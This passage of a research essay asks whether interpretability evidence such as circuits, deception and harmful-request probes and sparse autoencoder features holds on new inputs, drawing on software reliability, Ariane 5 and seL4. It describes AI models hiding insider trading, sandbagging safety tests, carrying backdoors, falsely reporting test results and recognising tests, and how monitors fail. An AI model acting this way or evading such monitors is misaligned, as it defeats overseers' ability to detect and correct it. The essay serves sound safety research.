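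Another difficulty is that a replacement model may reproduce the original model's outputs by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms return the same list. Olah warns of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) and builds a small model to illustrate it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found one form of this problem in a toy network whose true logic the researchers knew. The transcoder can rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations that gives the same results.

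A simple example shows why this could matter on new inputs. Suppose a model checks whether *A*, *B* and *C* are all 1. It computes *u* = max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) and then outputs max(0, *u* + *C* − 1). A one-step replacement outputs max(0, *A* + *B* + *C* − 2). The two agree on all eight combinations of 0 and 1, but if *A* and *B* are 0 and *C* takes the untested value 2, the model outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0. The replacement also contains nothing that corresponds to *u*, so if *u* stood for "this is probably a test", a researcher reading the graph would miss the most important step.

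Attempts to check whether attribution graphs hold on new inputs have so far been small. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* swapped the places named in two standard examples about capital cities. The results suggested that early and late layers differ in what generalises, but two examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study a related problem across versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Researchers often choose features whose activity closely tracks a behaviour, then switch them off or turn them up to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that how closely a feature tracks a behaviour doesn't, in general, determine how changing the feature will affect it. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain directions, and data from those prompts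 can't show how the output would respond to a change in any other direction.

In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top feature in a standard ranking hardly changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across the models, predictions extrapolated from observed activity got the direction of such changes right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than chance. Predictions from gradients, which measure how much a small change in a model's activations affects its output, were right in 91–97% of cases.

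These gradient results favour examining the model's computation over correlating its activations with behaviour, and they come from larger models than the circuit studies. However, the test prompts came from the same tasks as the prompts used to choose the features, so the study doesn't show how a measured effect would change on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says, citing work from 2025, that whole circuits often fail to generalise. If that is right, the complete reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues found may be an unusually favourable result.

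### Why some explanations carried over

The parts of the GPT-2 circuit that held up best were those that Wang and colleagues had also tested outside the original task. They calculated from the weights what a name mover head would copy if it attended fully to a given name. The result was that name, or close to it, in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also ran the duplicate token heads on strings of random tokens and found that the heads still attended to earlier occurrences of a repeated token. Nainani and colleagues found that the same name mover heads were just as important on the altered prompts and that no new ones were needed.

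The explanation wrongly assumed that only the second "John" mattered to the duplicate token heads. The original sentences couldn't have revealed the mistake, because no other name occurred twice. The compressed bracket models failed for a similar reason. The dimensions that Friedman and colleagues dropped made almost no difference on familiar patterns but mattered on others.

This pattern doesn't account for every failure. The simplification of forcing a head to attend to its best match did not depend on any particular data, but it still broke down on deeper nesting. Replacement models and misleading patches can get the mechanism wrong even on the original inputs, and new prompts expose the error only if the proposed and actual mechanisms behave differently on them. The pattern also comes from a handful of small models and is easier to see now that the results are known.

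A list of what the researchers averaged away or left out, with tests on inputs where those things might matter, would be more useful to a reviewer than a faithfulness score. For the circuit in GPT-2, adding one sentence to the input was enough to make them matter. Wang and colleagues had written such sentences themselves, but they tested only the full model on them, not the circuit.

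## Whether probes and learned features hold on new inputs

Circuit analysis is still mainly a research tool, but some developers already run probes on real traffic. Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Unlike a circuit explanation, a probe only has to find a pattern in the activations that accompanies lying or harmful intent, without explaining what produces it. It will work on new inputs only if the same pattern accompanies lying or harmful intent there too.

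### How a false cue gets into a probe

The simplest probe tested by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, scores every token of a prompt and averages the scores:

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens, and w is the list of learned weights. Training adjusts w and a constant added to s to bring the probe's output as close as possible to the labels, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt.

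A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, so the choice of threshold depends on how serious each error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions at 2. Attacks are rare, and the team wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user.

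This procedure doesn't favour the labelled property over anything else that accompanies it. Suppose a model's activations hold two signals, one for deception and one for a habit of wording. Each is +1 or −1, and in the training data they always agree. Any split of the weight between them fits the data equally well, and the usual penalty on large weights divides it evenly. A lie without the wording then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does an honest statement with the wording, so the probe can't tell them apart. If the model stores the wording at twice the strength, the same penalty gives the wording four times as much influence on the score. The honest statement then scores higher than the lie, and the AUROC on such cases falls below 0.5. A held-out test from the same pool would not reveal either problem.

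### A deception probe that transferred

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research designed their training data to keep such cues out. They paired each true statement with two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe read only the statement, without its last five tokens, so that the model could still have completed a text like "The blue whale is the" with either the truth or a lie. Since the words were identical in both versions, the probe had to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

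The team tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in very different situations. In one, the model plays a trading agent that has acted on an illegal tip and then hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

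This result suggests that a probe can sometimes work beyond its training distribution, since trading agents have little in common with facts about whales. But the false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary chat had nothing to do with deception. An honest answer from the trading agent is much more similar to a dishonest one than ordinary chat is. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) write in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and that later researchers found such probes flagging fiction and role play.

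### One kind of deception or many

Natarajan and colleagues repeated the recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of test cases. With the original pair of instructions, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on cases where the model's role pressures it to deny a fact it knows. When the team instead trained and tested a probe on the same set of cases, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. A developer who reported only the in-distribution result would therefore almost always have reported a near-perfect score.

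To find out what made the difference, the team trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for only 2.5%. In the same analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. The small effect of the facts is encouraging because it suggests that these probes don't depend much on subject matter. But the wording of a single prompt affects performance too much for a developer to treat it as a minor detail.

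The team then wrote 57 new pairs of instructions, some of them aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best of the targeted probes separately for each test set raised it by 0.108, to 0.797, but the team made that choice after seeing the results, so the larger gain is an upper bound. In a fairer test, they generated new scenarios for 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of them, but was among the three best probes in only 8. A company can gain from a matched probe only if it knows which kind of lie it is worried about.

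One of the team's examples shows how a probe can confuse deception with something close to it. The model is told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may have been reacting to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie.

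Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, offer a clue about when probes transfer to new inputs. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and got nearly perfect scores on held-out facts. On new cases, their best probe scored 0.992 on one set and 0.706 on another. In the easier set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same, and only the background information makes one of them a lie. In the harder set, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ. Two data sets labelled "deception" can therefore require a probe to detect different things. The easier set has only 54 examples, so the contrast is suggestive at most, but it fits the toy calculation.

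### Finding the direction that carries over

A low score on new inputs could mean that the model's activations lack the needed information, or that the probe uses the wrong part of the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separated these possibilities. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading case, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

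Yoo and Skapars then found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. A probe restricted to those directions, but trained on each new set's own labels, scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the directions contained information that the role-play probe had not used. They then searched these directions using labels from the new sets and found that 8 to 15 were enough. A probe trained only on role play and restricted to this smaller group scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on underperformance. The directions that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set of activations.

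A developer has no labels for unfamiliar inputs, so they cannot run that search. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to read the role-play examples at both ends of each direction, describe the contrast and rate how likely it was to hold elsewhere. They kept the 19 highest-rated directions. The score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the search that used labels.

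The repair is attractive because it uses no data from the new setting. The large difference between 78% and 25% matters for credit because a developer without labels from the new setting couldn't know which improvement to expect. The study used a single small model, as did most of these follow-up studies. None of them shows that the original probe fails on Llama 3.3 70B, and larger models may represent deception in ways that transfer more easily.

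### Probes for harmful requests

Harmful requests are easier to label than deceptive intentions, so a classifier's failures on them are easier to interpret. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same collections, but the classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

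The team also examined what the classifiers had learned. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did almost as well on familiar requests, which suggests that separating them doesn't require the model's activations. The team then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers also reacted to alarming words, raising false alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

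This was a severe test because when all the harmful examples come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, any difference in style between the two is a perfect cue. The catch rates also depend on a fixed threshold. If every score drops on a new collection, a classifier can miss nearly all the harmful requests while still ranking them above harmless ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites Fomin's earlier finding that the gap was 0.08 to 0.16 AUROC when the test left out one whole collection at a time, which is a large loss but well short of a collapse.

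David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, also tested a simple fix. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction to begin the response by classifying the message. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that the answer the user receives doesn't change. On collections left out of training, this raised the probe's AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model whose score was already close to the maximum.

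Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" helped the ranking as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", although the real names did better under a strict limit on false alarms. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Their evidence for the probe is a measured improvement on 13 benchmarks, which they can show without explaining the mechanism. This evidence supports using the probe on similar kinds of attack, but is weaker support for using it on attacks unlike any in the benchmarks.

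### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues knew in advance how their probes' inputs would differ from the training data. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of their probes only on short ones. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

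A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt, even if it responds correctly to the attack's own tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score +6 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

To address this, the team's design averages scores within stretches of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and uses the highest of these averages. It doesn't use the highest-scoring individual tokens because a very long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one that scores high by accident.

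| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token stretch | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

This is probably the clearest success so far in making a probe work beyond its training distribution. The team trained the chosen probe without any long prompts, then tested it on long attacks and long harmless prompts. Another probe, trained on long prompts, missed fewer long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The team also found that using a full language model for the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. These findings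 informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

The same probe did worse on other shifts, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several conversational turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised inside a story. No design did best on every kind of input. The improvement on long prompts therefore supports credit for long prompts, and a reviewer would need separate figures for conversations and disguised requests. A model under pressure to evade a probe is a harder case than any of these.

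### Whether sparse autoencoder features do better

Yoo and Skapars got their improvement by choosing directions whose descriptions sounded general. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to supply such directions from the start, so a probe built on their features might transfer better than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained an ordinary probe on only those features.

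The features gave no consistent advantage. When the team used validation scores to pick the best method for each task, they picked the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average score. It also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. For eight tasks, the team changed the test inputs, for example by altering the language of the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain probes outperformed the autoencoder probe on these inputs too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got disappointing results.

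Readable features helped explain some failures. The eight features chosen for recognising the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked each task's features by relevance, and removing the least relevant ones raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks examined. The third task seemed to need all eight features. Someone who can read a probe's inputs can sometimes find and remove a bad cue, which supports giving a safety case a little extra credit when the developer has done so and measured the result.

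These experiments concern concepts that somebody had already labelled. Grosse's sketch of a safety case requires finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders might still be useful for this, provided that a feature is active whenever its concept is present. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured a simple version of this property by paraphrasing a text and checking whether the features active on the original were still active.

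The autoencoders keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each token. In GPT-2, common features almost always stayed active after a paraphrase, but rare ones did so only 65% of the time in a small dictionary and 58.5% in a larger one with a larger *k*. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average, even though it made the reconstruction more accurate. Rare features tend to score just above the cutoff, so a small change can push them below it. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% switched off after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

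A developer who chose between autoencoders by their reconstruction error could therefore pick the one with less reliable features. Huang and colleagues also found a partial fix, which was to train the autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their competitors after a paraphrase. This raised the survival of rare features by 8.83 points on texts they had not used to design the method, and reconstruction stayed about as good as before.

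Some rare features may represent a particular word, and those should switch off when a paraphrase removes it. But the averages could also understate the problem for safety. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it is active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and leave out anything rarer because there are too few examples to measure. A feature for planning sabotage, if one exists, would probably be too rare to be included.

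### Training on a model's own lies

The failures on deception may occur because the training texts are artificial. In the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the researchers insert the statement, so the model doesn't generate it. Data that the studied model didn't write is called off-policy. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, by Kirch and colleagues, examined how such data affects probes for eight behaviours and found that a change of subject area hurt the deception probes most.

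Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to avoid artificial examples of lying. They asked a model a neutral question to establish what it believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. This gave them about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, with most of the lies written by the models themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds.

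These detectors are whole language models, so the result doesn't apply directly to probes. It does show that training a detector on a model's own lies isn't enough to make it generalise. Training on one kind of false claim of inability, about pictures made of text characters, helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Unexpectedly, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 without any training when the team asked it whether a transcript contained a lie.

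The labels were also a problem, because about 25% of them changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 re-examine the originals with fuller information. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors are random, even a perfect detector will have a measured AUROC of 1 − *e*. With 25% of labels wrong, that would be 0.75, about what the actual detectors scored on new kinds of lie.

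Random errors can't be the whole explanation, because the team trained on the corrected labels and reached 0.95 on familiar lies. Systematic errors are more worrying. If the labels always count role play as lying, a detector can learn to detect role play and get an excellent score on held-out data. Its score falls only on a data set whose labels contain a different error, or none.

### The missing examples of natural deception

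Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a lack of reliably labeled examples holds back all research on detecting deception. The detector that matters most for safety would catch strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To test it, researchers need enough examples that they can confidently call strategic deception or honesty.

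Part of the difficulty is telling strategic deception from a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes.

Role play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but it began by describing how it snapped to attention, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that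 it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so with such persistence that Smith and colleagues think it may have believed it, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie.

These doubts apply even to the best transfer result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe with instructions that began "Pretend you are", and the insider-trading test gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot. The probe may therefore have transferred from one pretence to another. That would still be transfer across very different subjects. The probe might also work on a model that deceives people in earnest, but the test doesn't show whether it would.

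One response to the labelling problem is to plant flaws in a model deliberately, which gives researchers reliable labels. Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 that behaved badly only when a trigger phrase appeared, and MacDiarmid and colleagues showed the same year that simple probes could catch them. Smith and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to natural deception, because a model trained this way may be acting on a conditioned reflex without aiming to mislead anyone. Success with planted backdoors is good evidence about other backdoors planted by similar training, but much weaker evidence about a deceptive strategy that arose on its own.

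Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could take labels from a model's written reasoning, but these would cover only deception that the model has put into words. They could also train a probe on simple lies and hope that it recognises strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but nobody could show this without labelled examples of strategic lies.

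A more promising approach is to look for false statements about what the agent did, a narrower target than strategic deception. An agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions, so it is easier to show that a statement about them is false than to show what the agent intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their data on "knowing falsehoods" partly in this way. The coding company could do the same with customers who agree to share their logs. It could compare a sample of the agent's reports with the test results, including reports the probe didn't flag, and calculate the share of false reports the probe catches in the agent's normal work. Someone would still have to separate lies from honest mistakes, and the figure would apply only to false reports that can be identified from the logs.

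## What software testing and proof establish, and under which conditions

Engineers who build flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems had to deal with untested inputs long before researchers began training probes on language models. They can test a program for a very long time, reuse one that has already worked, or prove that it has certain properties. A sceptic about interpretability can point to the limits of testing and reuse, and a defender can point to proof. Both comparisons are useful, but each method works only under certain conditions.

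### How many failure-free hours a failure rate needs

Suppose the coding company compares a random sample of customers' reports with the test logs and finds no false ones. If a share *p* of all reports is false, the chance that *n* sampled reports are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the share is below *p*, the company needs enough reports to bring that chance down to 5%:

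*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

About 3,000 clean reports support a rate below one in 1,000, and about three million support a rate below one in a million, so a claim ten times stricter takes ten times as much testing.

For a program that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assume that the program fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so its chance of surviving *t*₀ hours is e^(−λ*t*₀). A tester who starts out treating every value of λ as equally likely, and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

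*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing ten copies would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't make this kind of testing practical. Extrapolating from records of six programs, Butler and Finelli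 estimated that the last fault needing removal would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

These figures depend on how fast engineers can test, so a sceptic can't simply apply them to AI. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once, so three million test jobs may be affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and note that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. But they add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted, and whether the "oracle" that decides if each output was right can be.

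The oracle is the weak part of a test for deception. About a quarter of the labels in the data of Hopkins and colleagues changed on re-examination. Nobody can establish a rate of one lie in a million with an oracle that errs that often, however many tests they run.

### Tests that follow the pattern of real use

These calculations also assume that each test input occurs as often in testing as in use. Butler and Finelli define life testing as running a system under its actual operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. They note that the same operating system fails at very different rates at different sites. They knew of no measure of an environment's demands that would let engineers calculate the failure rate at one site from the rate at another.

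Three million clean reports on jobs from the company's own generator would therefore not establish a failure rate for customers. Agent B lies only when a job has all twenty of certain features. If half the generated jobs involved failed tests, it would lie in roughly one of every two million, but it would lie about every failure for a customer whose jobs always have all twenty features. Even testing on exact copies of customers' jobs might not be enough, because an agent, unlike ordinary software, may recognise that it is being tested.

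Developers also cite the good record of earlier models, and Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for such evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and one started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four safe models, the chance that the fifth is safe would be 5/6. Even this modest confidence may be too high, because the formula applies only if the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters and someone has established that the old ones were successes. Both conditions are equally doubtful for hidden goals in AI models.

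### Checks that fail together

Engineers have tried to overcome the limits of testing by combining several imperfect programs. Three teams write separate versions of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is hard to justify. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

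Testing can't easily settle whether software versions fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that even if joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would probably show none.

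A safety case that combines a probe with another monitor may depend on the assumption that the two fail independently. If each misses 5% of lies, both will miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same lies, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Two monitors trained on the same manufactured lies are likely to miss some of the same cases, so the company would have to measure how often that happens. It can do so only for the lies in its test set, which does not include the ones that matter most.

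### Why aircraft software can still earn certification

Engineers don't test aircraft software for 114,000 years before passengers fly on it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that, besides testing a program, they examine its design and construction until they have good reason to believe that it contains few faults or none. This confidence makes the tests more informative. If engineers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, *n* failure-free hours make it likely that the next 10*n* hours will also be failure-free.

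A manufacturer can then extend the claim in stages. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and the first year's experience supports the claim for the second year. Bloomfield and Rushby say this works only if the future resembles the past, and that software updates and changes in the environment need separate treatment. AI developers update their models often, so they would seldom meet these conditions for long.

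Most of the assurance comes from the engineer's confidence before testing. Suppose a program runs for *n* hours without failing, and any faults would make it fail at some constant rate. If the engineer was 95% sure beforehand that the program had no faults, the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is at most 3.6%, whatever that rate is. With only 50% initial confidence, the same tests leave a chance of up to about 40%.

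Interpretability could strengthen testing, because every behavioural test would be worth more if researchers understood a model well enough to justify strong confidence in it. But Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are opaque to detailed study. They also describe proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

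In-distribution interpretability results are particularly poorly suited to supplying the missing confidence. The engineer's 95% confidence has to cover faults anywhere in the program, including those that no test would trigger. Checking a circuit or probe only on the company's test jobs provides evidence mostly about those jobs, so it can't add the confidence that behavioural testing lacks, as a design review can for flight software.

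### How an argument about Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement, had to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

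The rocket had a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed primary unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had considered this kind of error during development. They found seven variables that could overflow and protected four. Protecting all seven would have used more computing time, and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The horizontal value stayed within its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation that overflowed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project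 had kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

According to the Inquiry Board, when the engineers decided to leave the variable unprotected, they had not analysed or fully understood what values it could take after lift-off. Their conclusion was true of Ariane 4, but they hadn't worked out why, which made it harder to notice that it depended on the trajectory and could fail on another rocket.

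Knowing a mechanism may not justify conclusions beyond the tested inputs if the reasoning depends on an unstated assumption. The Ariane engineers reasoned about how their software worked, but they relied on a fact about its environment that they had not written down. The explanation of GPT-2's name circuit similarly relied on the unstated assumption that only one name in the sentence occurs twice.

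The inquiry also gives some reason for hope, because anyone who had checked the old argument against the new trajectory would have seen the problem. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed it, and simulations after the accident reproduced the whole failure. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. They had also used a simulated unit in the overall system tests, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the software about the values of quantities, check it against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

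A developer who reuses a probe can only partly follow these recommendations. The Ariane engineers could name the variable, its limit and the trajectory that would exceed it. The coding company can list the programming languages and kinds of job in its test set, but it doesn't know what quantity must stay within what bounds for the probe to keep working. If it has also retrained the agent, both the software and the environment have changed.

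### What a proof about an operating system assumes

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A well-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do with memory and hardware. *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code conform to an abstract specification. According to the seL4 project, the proof also rules out classes of common errors, including the kind of arithmetic exception that destroyed Ariane 5.

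Like any proof, it depends on premises, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. They include the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for the ARM version) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly and left it in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and runs within its operating conditions.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

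The proof checker doesn't ensure that the team identified every condition needed for the part of the proof about the kernel's own use of memory, so the reader has to trust that they did. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still obtain secret information from how long an operation takes. The guarantees also apply only to certain configurations of the kernel.

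A reviewer of a tested program has to consider every input outside the tests. With the proof of seL4, the reviewer has a short list of specific assumptions to examine, each of which can be checked separately. This is a great improvement, but faults can still occur wherever an assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini note that any proof concerns a formal description of a program and its environment, and the real environment may differ. In 2011 they also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

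An interpretability team could list its assumptions too, but it would have more trouble knowing whether the list was complete. In most of the seL4 proof, the checker rejects any step whose premises are missing. Researchers who run a probe on held-out data and report a score of 95% have no such check. They can write down the assumptions they have thought of, as the Ariane engineers could have done, and still overlook the one that fails.

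### A proof about a small transformer

If researchers could turn an explanation of a neural network into a proof, they would not have to guess how far the explanation extends. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

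Each network has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four numbers. Each increase of one in a number's size multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which requires no understanding. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to write shorter proofs:

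| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the mechanism | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | How the network's parts combine | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | That attention depends mainly on size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

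The second proof works because the head computes an average. For the sequence 7, 12, 30, 20, the proof keeps 30 as the largest number and 20 as the last. It then checks the simpler sequences that use those two and at most one of the others. If the network answers all of these correctly, it must also answer correctly when 7 and 12 appear together. The proof therefore covers millions of mixed sequences without running the network on them.

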